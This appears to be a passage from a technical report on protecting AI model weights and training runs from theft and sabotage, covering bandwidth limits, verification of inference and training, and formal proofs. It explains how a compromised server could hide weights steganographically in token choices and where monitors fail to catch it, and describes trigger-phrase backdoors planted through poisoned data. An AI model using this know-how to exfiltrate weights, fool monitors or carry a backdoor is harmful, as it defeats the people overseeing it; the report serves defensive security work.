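The draft also calls for accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory. Weights would then arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them only after blocking that access. This would make the enclosure much smaller, because Linux would be outside it. Current chips fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, the protection depends on the host processor's own secure area.

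The SL5 draft barely mentions proofs, which is surprising given RAND's design. NIST's catalogue has optional controls that require developers to provide a formal security policy and a proof that the design is consistent with it, but the draft does not select them. Proofs can take as long to prepare as buildings, so a lab that waits for a later version of the standard to mention them may start too late.

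### How long would 2 terabytes take?

The draft leaves the size of the outward limit open, so the figures here are only an illustration. Two trillion weights of one byte each take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. If a Weight Enclave can send out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses all of that capacity needs

2,000 / 10 = 200 days.

A thief may accept a lower-quality copy. Storing each weight in two bits instead of eight would make the model somewhat worse, but the file would be a quarter of the size and take 50 days to transfer.

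Enforcing the limit in software leaves room for errors in both the code and the specification. A gateway could add up the bytes it has sent each day and refuse any packet that would take the total over 10 gigabytes. A proof would expose a total that wraps around to zero, as the message counter in hpke-rs did, but not a flawed specification that resets the total at midnight. That reset would let an attacker send 20 gigabytes within a few minutes, half before midnight and half after. A cable connection that physically cannot run faster than 0.93 megabits a second avoids both problems without a proof.

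All copies of a model have to share one limit on outgoing data. If ten enclaves hold the same 2-terabyte model and each may send 10 gigabytes a day, an attacker who controls them all can take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the whole model in 20 days.

The limit also has to leave room for the model's answers. A token of English text is about four bytes, so 10 gigabytes a day is enough for 2.5 billion tokens, or half a million for each of 5,000 researchers. A popular public service needs far more. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres.

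| Outward limit per day | Text it can carry | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if compressed fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 250 million tokens | 2,000 days | 500 days |
| 10 gigabytes | 2.5 billion tokens | 200 days | 50 days |
| 500 gigabytes | 125 billion tokens | 4 days | 1 day |
| 4 terabytes | 1 trillion tokens | 12 hours | 3 hours |

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. To keep the output small, they suggest removing the model's written-out reasoning from answers before they leave, summarising results inside the enclave, or moving tools that need a lot of data into it. The most capable model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside could carry it out.

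The SL5 draft describes a network with no public-facing systems. It is meant mainly for a lab whose models do much of its AI research, where the most valuable model may never serve the public. For such a model, a bandwidth limit has few drawbacks and is effective against theft of the weights.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls the inference server can hide the weights in the model's answers instead of sending them as a suspicious file. Wherever two words fit equally well, such as "big" and "large", the server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An outside accomplice, who may be an ordinary customer, collects the answers and reads off the bits. Hiding a message in harmless-looking data is called steganography.

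Filters that look for odd text are easy to evade, because weights can be hidden in sentences that read normally. Rinberg and colleagues instead check whether the model would have chosen those words. Language models choose tokens partly at random, but a number called the seed determines the random part, so anyone with the same model, request and seed can repeat the choice.

In the sampling method they mainly use, the server takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a random number derived from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "big" has a probability of 0.5 and "large" 0.4, which gives logarithms of −0.69 and −0.92. If the seed adds 0.10 to "big" and 0.60 to "large", the totals are −0.59 and −0.32, so an honest server has to pick "large". If the server sends "big" instead, a checking server that repeats the calculation will detect the mismatch.

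The rounding differences described earlier prevent an exact check. If the totals had been −0.320 and −0.321, two honest servers might have picked different words. The checker therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker can hide data in them. Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much. If the checker would accept K different versions of an answer, choosing among them can convey at most

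log₂ K bits.

Suppose the checker would accept either of two tokens at five positions in a 1,000-token answer, and only one token at every other position. Then K is 2^5, or 32, and the answer can carry five hidden bits. Without the checker, a server that could choose between two tokens at every position could send 1,000 hidden bits.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, they reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5%, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

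The false-positive rate is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract but as 0.01% in its introduction. The difference matters because the method judges one token at a time. At 0.01%, about one in ten honest answers of 1,000 tokens would contain a false alarm, and at 1% nearly all would.

The check takes little compute because the checking server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, typically three to ten times as fast as writing them. The server also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 500 answers contain hidden data and the lab checks 1% of all answers, the chance that it checks none of the 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A cryptographic proof can instead show that a server calculated an answer correctly, but producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

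Checking a sample afterwards may not catch a fast theft in time. An attacker who controls 10,000 servers needs only 200 megabytes from each to get a 2-terabyte model. A bandwidth limit gives the lab time to find the mismatches and shut the servers down.

The scheme also relies on several components that the attacker must not control. Some have to keep a log that nobody can alter, match every answer to a request, and select answers for checking in a way the attacker can't predict. Engineers could build these small tasks into a verified gateway. The checking server is much larger, because it has to run the model and hold a copy of the weights, but the lab can isolate it and let it send out only a short report of mismatches.

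### An alarm that can run for years

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried to turn this check into a practical alarm. Their first version used the classifier from the earlier work, which labels tokens safe, suspicious or dangerous, and went off at the first dangerous token. In one set of tests, where the attacker did not know the random numbers that the seed produced, the alarm missed every attack and went off on every stream of honest traffic.

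The classifier missed the attacks because it flagged a token as dangerous only if the token was also outside the model's top eight choices, and the attacker used only likely tokens. The earlier paper did not specify how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the failure is partly due to the simple alarm rule.

Their replacement combines weak evidence from many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

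1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding would rarely cause, and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. A theorem from 1939 then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 200 on honest traffic is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If an attack raises the share of suspicious answers to 40%, the score typically reaches 200 after about 20 answers.

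Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm to go off at 200. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%, after allowing for errors in estimating q, as long as honest traffic stays similar to the traffic they used for calibration. The new alarm never went off on honest traffic. When the attacker did not know the random numbers, it caught every attack on four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

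An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can choose to hide data only where two tokens nearly tie and rounding could have caused the mismatch. A server that picks its own tokens needs the seed, so a lab should plan for this attacker. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches are more common, it did not catch a faster leak of 0.03 bits per token in any test, each of which ran for 250 answers.

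The researchers estimated q for each model from only 125 honest answers. Even if a certain kind of mismatch never occurred in that sample, they had to allow for a true rate of up to about 5.6%. With millions of honest answers, a lab could probably set q much lower and detect slower leaks.

Even the leak that the monitor missed would be slow. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes would take about 530 trillion tokens. A service that sends a trillion tokens a day would need roughly 530 days, or 130 if the thief compressed the weights fourfold, while copying them openly would take half a day. At the 2.5 billion tokens a day that fit within the 10-gigabyte limit, the theft would take more than 500 years. However, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, or nine long answers, which is another reason to keep keys in a separate store.

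Repeating the calculation also fails to catch leaks that the model was trained to produce. If a saboteur has trained a model to reveal secret data when given a certain phrase, the checking server will produce the same answer and report a match. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude models that reveal their own weights as part of their intended behaviour.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

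A thief can also copy much of what a model does without taking any weights. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to respond the same way. In 2023, Stanford researchers paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 example answers and used them to train Alpaca, a small model that behaved much like OpenAI's in early tests. The examples take up roughly 20 megabytes, which would pass through a gateway limited to 10 gigabytes a day in about three minutes.

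Companies now do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. At 1,000 tokens each, the answers would total 64 gigabytes, which is less than a week's traffic under the same limit.

No gateway can prevent this by checking the answers. If a student and a competitor send the same question with the same seed, the correct answer is the same sequence of bytes for both, so any check on the answer that lets the student have it also lets the competitor have it. Inference checking would even assure the competitor that the answer is genuine.

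Thiergart and colleagues include a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because others could use them for distillation. A lab can verify customers' identities, limit each account's usage and look for groups of accounts that send systematic questions. It can also withhold the model's reasoning, which helps a competitor more than the final answer does and also uses bandwidth. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but a patient competitor can spread the questions over more accounts.

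Distillation is a much smaller danger for a model that only a few hundred vetted people can use, since a competitor would first have to recruit one of them. It also usually produces a weaker model than the original, and the competitor needs chips and engineers to train it. Someone who steals the weights gets the full model at once, so companies that offer a model to the public still have good reason to guard its weights.

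## Can verification protect a training run from sabotage?

A gateway that limits what leaves a data centre does little against sabotage, because a saboteur only needs to get something in. Training repeats one calculation many times. In its simplest form, each step is

w′ = w − η · g(w, b),

where w is the current weights, b is a batch of training data, g is the program that computes the gradients, and η is the learning rate, a setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. An attacker could tamper with the program, the data or the setting. They could also change the weights directly, in memory or in a stored checkpoint. Every step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a change can carry through to the finished model.

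### From source code to the running program

Engineers review source code, but a cluster runs compiled files. If every machine refuses files without a valid signature, an intruder can't simply swap one file for another. The signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the server that compiles the code, because the lab will then sign the altered file itself.

Reproducible builds deal with this problem. Engineers remove everything that makes compiled files vary, such as timestamps, so the same source always produces the same bytes. Two separately managed machines compile the code, and the lab signs the result only if the two files' hashes match. Comparing the XZ Utils release with a build from its public source should have exposed the backdoor. But matching builds can't reveal malicious code in the source, or a bug in a compiler that both machines use.

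### Proofs about tensor compilers

A tensor is an array of numbers, and a tensor compiler turns a model's description into instructions for accelerators. It reorders, merges and splits calculations to make them faster, which leaves many opportunities for error. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) reports that testing led to fixes for more than 142 bugs in XLA, Google's tensor compiler, with fixes for 103 more under way. Silent bugs, which let the program keep running but produce wrong numbers, matter most for sabotage. A saboteur could plant one, and anyone who found it would probably take it for an accident.

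Researchers can already prove that some of these transformations are correct, including the division of a model across many chips. Suppose one chip processes 100 tokens with an average error of 2, and another processes 300 tokens with an average error of 4. The overall average is (100 × 2 + 300 × 4) / 400 = 3.5. A program that averages the two averages gets 3, which gives the first chip's tokens too much influence. Training would continue normally, but the model would learn slightly the wrong thing.

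*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes TrainVerify, a tool that proves that a plan for distributed training is mathematically equivalent to the original model. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports that TrainVerify takes days for Llama-3.1-405B and presents a faster tool, Scalify. Scalify checked versions of Llama-3 and Mixtral within minutes on an ordinary computer, though its tests covered only inference. Even a check that takes days is practical for a training run that lasts months, provided the engineers don't keep changing the plan.

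Other proofs cover the small programs that run on a GPU, called kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) describes a tool that starts from a mathematical specification of what the GPU program should compute. The tool then tries to prove that the program finishes, gives the right output within a stated tolerance, leaves other memory alone and has no data races. A data race is a fault in which the result depends on which of two threads reaches a piece of memory first.

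The researchers checked 149 programs, including every one in three versions of FlashAttention, widely used code for a central step in language models. They proved 83 correct and traced the failures to 38 bugs. One was a data race that never appeared in 17,760 test runs. Such a bug would be useful to a saboteur because ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

Testing is also a weak safeguard for AI-written GPU code. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 such programs that had passed a public system's tests and found that 39.5% were broken. Some gave different results from run to run, and others failed when the input size changed.

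A buyer has to check how each proof treats arithmetic. TensorLean bounds rounding errors, but *LARK* (2026), another project that proves GPU programs correct in Lean, treats numbers as exact and leaves rounding and overflow to testing. A proof about exact numbers would miss that 300 × 300 becomes infinity instead of 90,000 in a common 16-bit format, where the largest finite number is 65,504.

TensorLean's proofs also stop at PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA's closed software translates into the GPU's own instructions. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes AI-written proofs that individual optimisations in LLVM, an open compiler framework, preserve a program's meaning. Outsiders can't easily write similar proofs for the translation into NVIDIA's GPU instructions, which are partly undocumented.

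### Changing the weights in memory

Correct code does not protect the weights if something else on the machine overwrites them. The security company Eclypsium demonstrated this with NVIDIA in October 2026. Their report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), explains that a sufficiently privileged component can change a model in memory "after the normal verification steps have completed".

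The Chinese-language article *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two examples of model tampering. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) adds a scenario from the report in which tampering makes a coding model write insecure code.

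Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Eclypsium sells protection for AI servers and belongs to NVIDIA's programme for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA has launched its own security platform, and its spokesperson said that strong memory protection blocks this kind of attack. But according to 何, two independent hardware experts supported the findings. The basic claim is also hard to dispute, since software with enough control over a machine can write to its memory. We can learn little from the demonstration about how often an attacker could gain that much control at a well-defended lab.

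The researchers attacked a finished model, but weights sit in the same kind of memory during training. If an attacker altered them there, the next checkpoint would save the altered weights, and the lab's own system would sign it. NVIDIA signs published models by listing every file's fingerprint and signing the list, so users can check who released a model and whether it has changed since. A signature on a checkpoint can likewise reveal changes made in storage, but it does not show that the training program produced those weights.

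### Training the same model twice

A lab can check whether the program produced those weights by rerunning part of the training on other machines. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, and the lab picks ten at random. For each one, a separate cluster starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of the interval, repeats the steps with the same data and compares its result with the next checkpoint. For a run that cost $200 million, this would add about $2 million.

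If the attacker interfered with 300 of the 1,000 intervals, the chance that the lab's 10 random checks include none of them is about 0.7^10, or 3%. If the attacker interfered with only one, the chance is 99%. Random checks are therefore effective against sabotage that slows learning throughout the run, but poor at finding a single change. Later training may gradually erase a change made early on, so a saboteur has good reason to act near the end, and the lab should always repeat the last few intervals.

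Repeating the whole training run also catches single changes, but it doubles the computation. Refereed delegation lets a referee settle any dispute with little computation. In Verde, a 2025 system from the company Gensyn, two parties carry out the same training and keep fingerprints of their intermediate results. If the final fingerprints match, the referee accepts the model. Otherwise the referee compares fingerprints from halfway through to find which half contains the first disagreement, then keeps halving that section in the same way. Finding one step among 100,000 takes at most 17 comparisons. The parties then search within that step for the first operation on which they disagree, and the referee repeats only that operation to see who is right.

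*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that Verde needs at least one honest party. A lab could use two of its own clusters, with different administrators, as the parties. But if an attacker got the same malicious update into both clusters, they would produce the same corrupted model and the referee would accept it.

Rounding causes more trouble when repeating a training run than when repeating a single answer. Each training step builds on the last, so a tiny difference can grow over thousands of steps until two honest runs have visibly different weights. Even one differing bit changes a fingerprint completely. The lab could accept small differences, but a saboteur could then hide changes among them.

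Verde's developers wrote a software library that carries out additions in the same order on every type of GPU, which slows the calculations somewhat. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer instead calculates with extra precision, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in close cases. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, one chip might get 2.4999 and round down, while another gets 2.5001 and would round up. The second chip follows the record and rounds down as well. The researchers obtained identical results on three types of GPU, but the largest language model they tested was GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

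A lab could avoid much of this by using identical chips and settings for both runs, but it would lose some protection because both clusters would share any flaw or backdoor in the chips. Some mismatches will still come from faulty chips or memory errors, so engineers would have to investigate each one before concluding that someone had attacked the run.

*SENTINEL* (2026) describes an alternative that needs less computation, for training spread over many machines, some of which an attacker may control. Extra machines check the numbers passed between parts of the model for unusual values. The method assumes that trusted machines run the first layer and the last two layers. The largest model tested had about four billion weights. An attacker who keeps every value within its normal range may well escape detection.

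### What FlashProve proves

Recomputation requires a trusted second machine that holds the weights, but a cryptographic proof does not. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces proofs called zkSNARKs. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint tied to one exact set of weights. For each answer, a program called the prover creates a proof that the committed model produced that answer. Another program, the verifier, checks the proof without seeing the weights.

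Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a server multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and claims that the result is C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the server returns 51 as the last number. With r = (1, 2), the left side is (63, 143) and the right side is (63, 145), which exposes the error. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 64 billion multiplications of single numbers, and the check takes 48 million. FlashProve's method is more complicated because it also has to hide the weights and cover a whole model.

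Anthropic tested FlashProve, its prototype for provable inference, on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second. This is much faster than earlier systems, which needed hundreds of seconds per token, but it still takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a request can have at most 1,024 tokens.

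This would catch an attack like Eclypsium's. If someone altered the weights in memory and the answer changed, the server could not produce a valid proof that the committed weights gave that answer. Razzaq lists detecting tampered inference servers among the uses Anthropic has in mind.

The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that, in their protocol, honest proofs pass, false claims almost never pass, and a proof reveals nothing about the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the theorem about false claims covers. Everyday users run a faster C++ verifier, which agreed with the Lean one on every test proof but has no such proof itself. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them.

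The prover hasn't been formally verified either. A bug in it shouldn't let a false claim through, because the verifier checks the prover's output. But a bug could leak information about the weights, and an attacker who controlled the prover could hide weights in the random-looking data in a proof. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, more than 4,000 times the size of the answer, so a lab worried about theft should check proofs inside the facility and send out only the result.

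FlashProve also proves a whole-number version of the model, because the cryptography needs exact arithmetic. Song objects that real servers use rounded decimals and sometimes choose a different token, and then an honest provider can't produce a proof. His own system checks random samples of the real calculation and allows for rounding. It is designed to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model to save money. With its default settings, it can accept an answer even if just under half the computation is wrong, so it is no use against a saboteur, who may need to change only one step.

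### Why proving training is harder

Training a model involves calculating gradients and updating weights as well as running the model. If proving all of these steps took 72 times the original computation, the same ratio as for inference, proving a 60-day run would take about 12 years on the same cluster.

The commitment is another problem because training changes the weights at every step. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to Maverick's weights, which is acceptable for serving requests because one commitment covers about 16 million of them. Repeating the commitment for 100,000 training steps would take more than seven years on one machine, so a proof system for training would need a much faster way to update it.

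A lab can check its own training by running it twice, which takes about double the compute, rather than the more than 70 times needed for a cryptographic proof. Proofs make more sense for a customer or regulator who can't see the weights and doesn't trust the lab's machines. For the lab, their main advantage is that they would still work if an attacker controlled every machine that did the training, as long as the verifier and the original data and code were sound.

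### Poisoned data passes every check

None of these methods evaluates the content of the training data. A proof of training would show that the final weights follow from a particular program, dataset and starting point. If the dataset contains poisoned documents, the proof is still valid, because the model learns from them exactly as the program specifies.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model with very few malicious documents. In the experiment mentioned earlier, which researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025, each malicious document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The trained models produced gibberish whenever they saw the phrase. Using 250 of these documents worked for every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers had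 expected that larger models might need more. One hundred documents did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Adding clean data may not weaken a poisoning attack. Suppose a program predicts the next word only by counting which words followed each phrase in its training data. If the trigger phrase appears in 250 poisoned documents and nowhere else, another trillion words of clean text would not change the program's prediction after that phrase, because the clean text never contains it. Real language models generalise between phrases, so the comparison is loose.

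The researchers did not know whether the same small number would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Frontier models are far larger than any they trained, and producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, writing subtly insecure code.

Checking a random sample of documents by hand would not help much. If the largest model's 260 billion training tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of coming across any of the 250 poisoned documents. Automatic filters can examine every document, but their designers need to know what to look for.

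Verification can still keep the data from changing after the lab has approved it. The lab can fingerprint each document, sign the full list and have a small verified program reject any batch that contains anything not on the list. An intruder then can't add documents during the run. If someone later discovers a poisoned document, the records show when the model first saw it and which checkpoints were saved before that.

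### Which sabotage gets through

| What the attacker changes | What verification can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled training program | Prevent the altered file from running, through signatures and reproducible builds | Malicious source code that reviewers approved |
| Compiler output or GPU programs | Prevent errors in the parts with proofs | Closed software, and rounding or overflow where the proof leaves them out |
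| Stored checkpoint | Prevent the lab from loading it, through signatures | Changes made before signing |
| Weights in memory during training | Detect the change by repeating that part of the run | Changes in parts that nobody repeats |
| Data after approval | Prevent it from entering the run | Poison that was already in the data |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | Prevent changes without approval | A bad choice by someone with permission |

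Bad settings may be the hardest of these kinds of sabotage to catch. An engineer could choose a learning rate that is slightly too low, and checks using builds, proofs and repeated calculations would all still pass because the cluster had used that rate correctly. No specification can require the best learning rate, because nobody knows what it is before the run. Requiring a second person to approve each setting and doing short trial runs with different values would help, but both could miss a small change.

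## Can AI make verification cheap enough, and fast enough?

Specialists have written most proofs about software by hand, and seL4's first proof took 11 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. But similar models are making it much cheaper to find and exploit bugs, so a lab that wants to rely on proofs would need to finish them before attackers exploit the bugs in its software.

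### From tests to theorems

The project built on existing tests used by Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which looks for bugs in open-source libraries by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of a library's functions.

A test like this already defines what an input is and what counts as a failure, so it is close to being a specification. The team used 239 tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and each theorem has roughly this form:

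for every input x smaller than 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally on x, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

A fuzzer might try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Programmers can also write checks into the code, called assertions, such as "decompressing the compressed file gives back the original". If a test contains an assertion, the theorem also covers the behaviour that the assertion checks.

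Claude proved these theorems about compiled programs for RISC-V processors, using the proof assistant Rocq. Working on compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base and spares anyone from rewriting a library in a special language, but it also makes the proofs very long. In compiled code, the invariant for the copying function described earlier would also have to state which register holds i, where the buffer begins, and that the loop has not overwritten the function's return address.

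OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Both it and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) put the total at 180 million lines, 900 times the length of seL4's first proof. Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read all of it.

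The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude patched some programs before proving the theorem, so those results do not apply to the unpatched versions still in use. It failed to prove the theorem for some other targets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work. Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET gives the computing cost, which a lab would need to plan something similar.

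Claude also proved some stronger results. It showed that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. To test that description, the team ran 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and on CPython, the standard interpreter. The results matched 99.95% of the time. OpenNET reports that the differences in the remaining programs, about 850, were known edge cases.

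### How far is "no crash" from "secure"?

The 239 tests average about two per library, and each theorem covers only the code its test can reach. The table describes a hypothetical library with the same kind of proof, which an AI lab uses to check signed requests for model weights.

| Flaw in the library | Would the theorem rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A malformed 10-megabyte request overflows a buffer in a tested function | Yes |
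| The same overflow happens in a function that no test calls | No |
| An overflow needs a request larger than 64 megabytes | No |
| Two threads change the same record at once | No, because the model has only one thread |
| The program loads an attacker's copy of another library while running | No, because the model leaves out such loading |
| The response time reveals part of a key | No, because a leak is not a crash |
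| The library accepts a forged signature | Only if the test has an assertion against it |

A forged signature would probably worry a lab most. Suppose a function that should check signatures always returns "valid". It never crashes, and proving that is easier than for the correct function because there is less code.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a logic bug as a conflict between what software does and the unwritten rules for what it should do. Automated tools rarely detect logic bugs because the program keeps running. A crash is a failure in almost any program, so one general specification works for 123 libraries. But someone has to write down who may read the weights at a particular lab. AI can help find logic bugs without a proof. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models for this, and the simplest worked best.

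Each theorem also applies to only one compiled version. A July message published by Openwall (2026) describes flaws in cJSON, a library that reads the common data format JSON. Some cause a crash only when the library is built with two error-detecting tools on and compiler optimisation off, while other builds silently return an empty result. A proof about a RISC-V build therefore doesn't automatically apply to the Intel or AMD build that a data centre would run.

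Researchers are starting to close that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program compiled for 64-bit x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The team combined AI models with expert guidance and found x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code also writes proofs about compiled code, according to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

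### What the AI proved and what people had to do

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports which parts of the team's proofs AI could handle. The team translated eight pieces of cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and used two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph.

In February 2026 Aleph proved two theorems about a function that sets how far a cryptographic protocol shrinks a problem in each round. Let c be the current size, f the final size and m the largest step allowed, all measured in powers of two. If no new input is due, the function returns the smaller of c − f and m. With c = 20, f = 5 and m = 4, for example, it returns 4. The first theorem is that the result never exceeds m, and the second is that it never exceeds c − f. Aleph split each proof into cases by which number was smaller. It also found that only the second theorem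 needs the condition c > f, without which the subtraction could fall below zero.

These small theorems show why people still have to read what an AI has proved. A broken function that always returned 0 would satisfy both, but the protocol would then never shrink the problem. Klaus and colleagues also present the limit of c − f as a general one. That limit does hold in general, but the formal theorem proves it only for rounds with no new input.

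The AI provers reliably followed a program's branches, did simple arithmetic and tidied up the translated code. People had to connect the code to more abstract algebra, find loop invariants and decide what to assume about outside components. Klaus and colleagues stress that two theorems are a small sample, and they expect the division of work to shift.

It probably has. A program that reads files of up to 64 megabytes needs loops, so Claude must have found many loop invariants in the October project. Loop invariants can still be difficult. Runtime Verification, the company where Klaus and her colleagues work, describes a proof about Linux code that had a known memory bug. The central part of the proof was complete, but four smaller theorems still needed proofs, and reasoning about loops was one of the hard parts.

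At Microsoft, AI agents now do much of the proof work for SymCrypt. They draft Lean specifications from the official standards, write proofs and repair them after changes. People review the specifications and the main theorems. Microsoft writes that this can dramatically speed up work that used to take specialists months, but gives no figures. Cryptography is a favourable case for this approach because its standards are precise.

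The HighVoltage project is closer to what a lab needs. Galois and Math, Inc. are each trying to verify about 1,200 lines of C that carry out the handshake in Linux's version of WireGuard. Galois is using established tools in Rocq, and Math, Inc. is using newer ones in Lean. They want to prove in days or weeks, instead of person-years, that the code is memory-safe and follows the protocol. Galois would count either a finished proof or a detailed account of the obstacles as a success, but its project description includes neither. The specification will matter a great deal, because the attack on Wi-Fi exploited a step that an earlier handshake proof had left out.

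### Specifications and models

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. In mathematics, for example, Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

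Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, but the hypothesis is short, so mathematicians can check that the formal statement is the right one. A kernel's specification is harder to check, because it can run to thousands of lines and no textbook contains a correct version to compare it with.

Engineers can sometimes use old code as the specification. Alcides Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions that the company Harmonic used its AI agent to prove that a faster version of a C library for large-number arithmetic is equivalent to the original. This is useful when a lab wants to speed up a trusted component without changing its behaviour, but any mistake in the original becomes part of the specification.

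A proof also needs a mathematical model of the software or hardware it is about. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each copy on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second AI agent reviewed the result. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, covering about 16% of CPython. The work had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt memory. But only tests connect the Lean copies to the real functions, so a difference that appears on one input in a billion could go unnoticed.

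Hardware models have improved where the designs are open. Researchers have proved a theorem about xv6, a small teaching kernel, on a model of a RISC-V machine with eight cores, interrupts, power cuts and a disk controller that writes directly to memory. AI could help write a similar model of a GPU, but the AI would have to infer undocumented behaviour from experiments, and nobody could be sure it had found all of it.

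### Proofs that cheat

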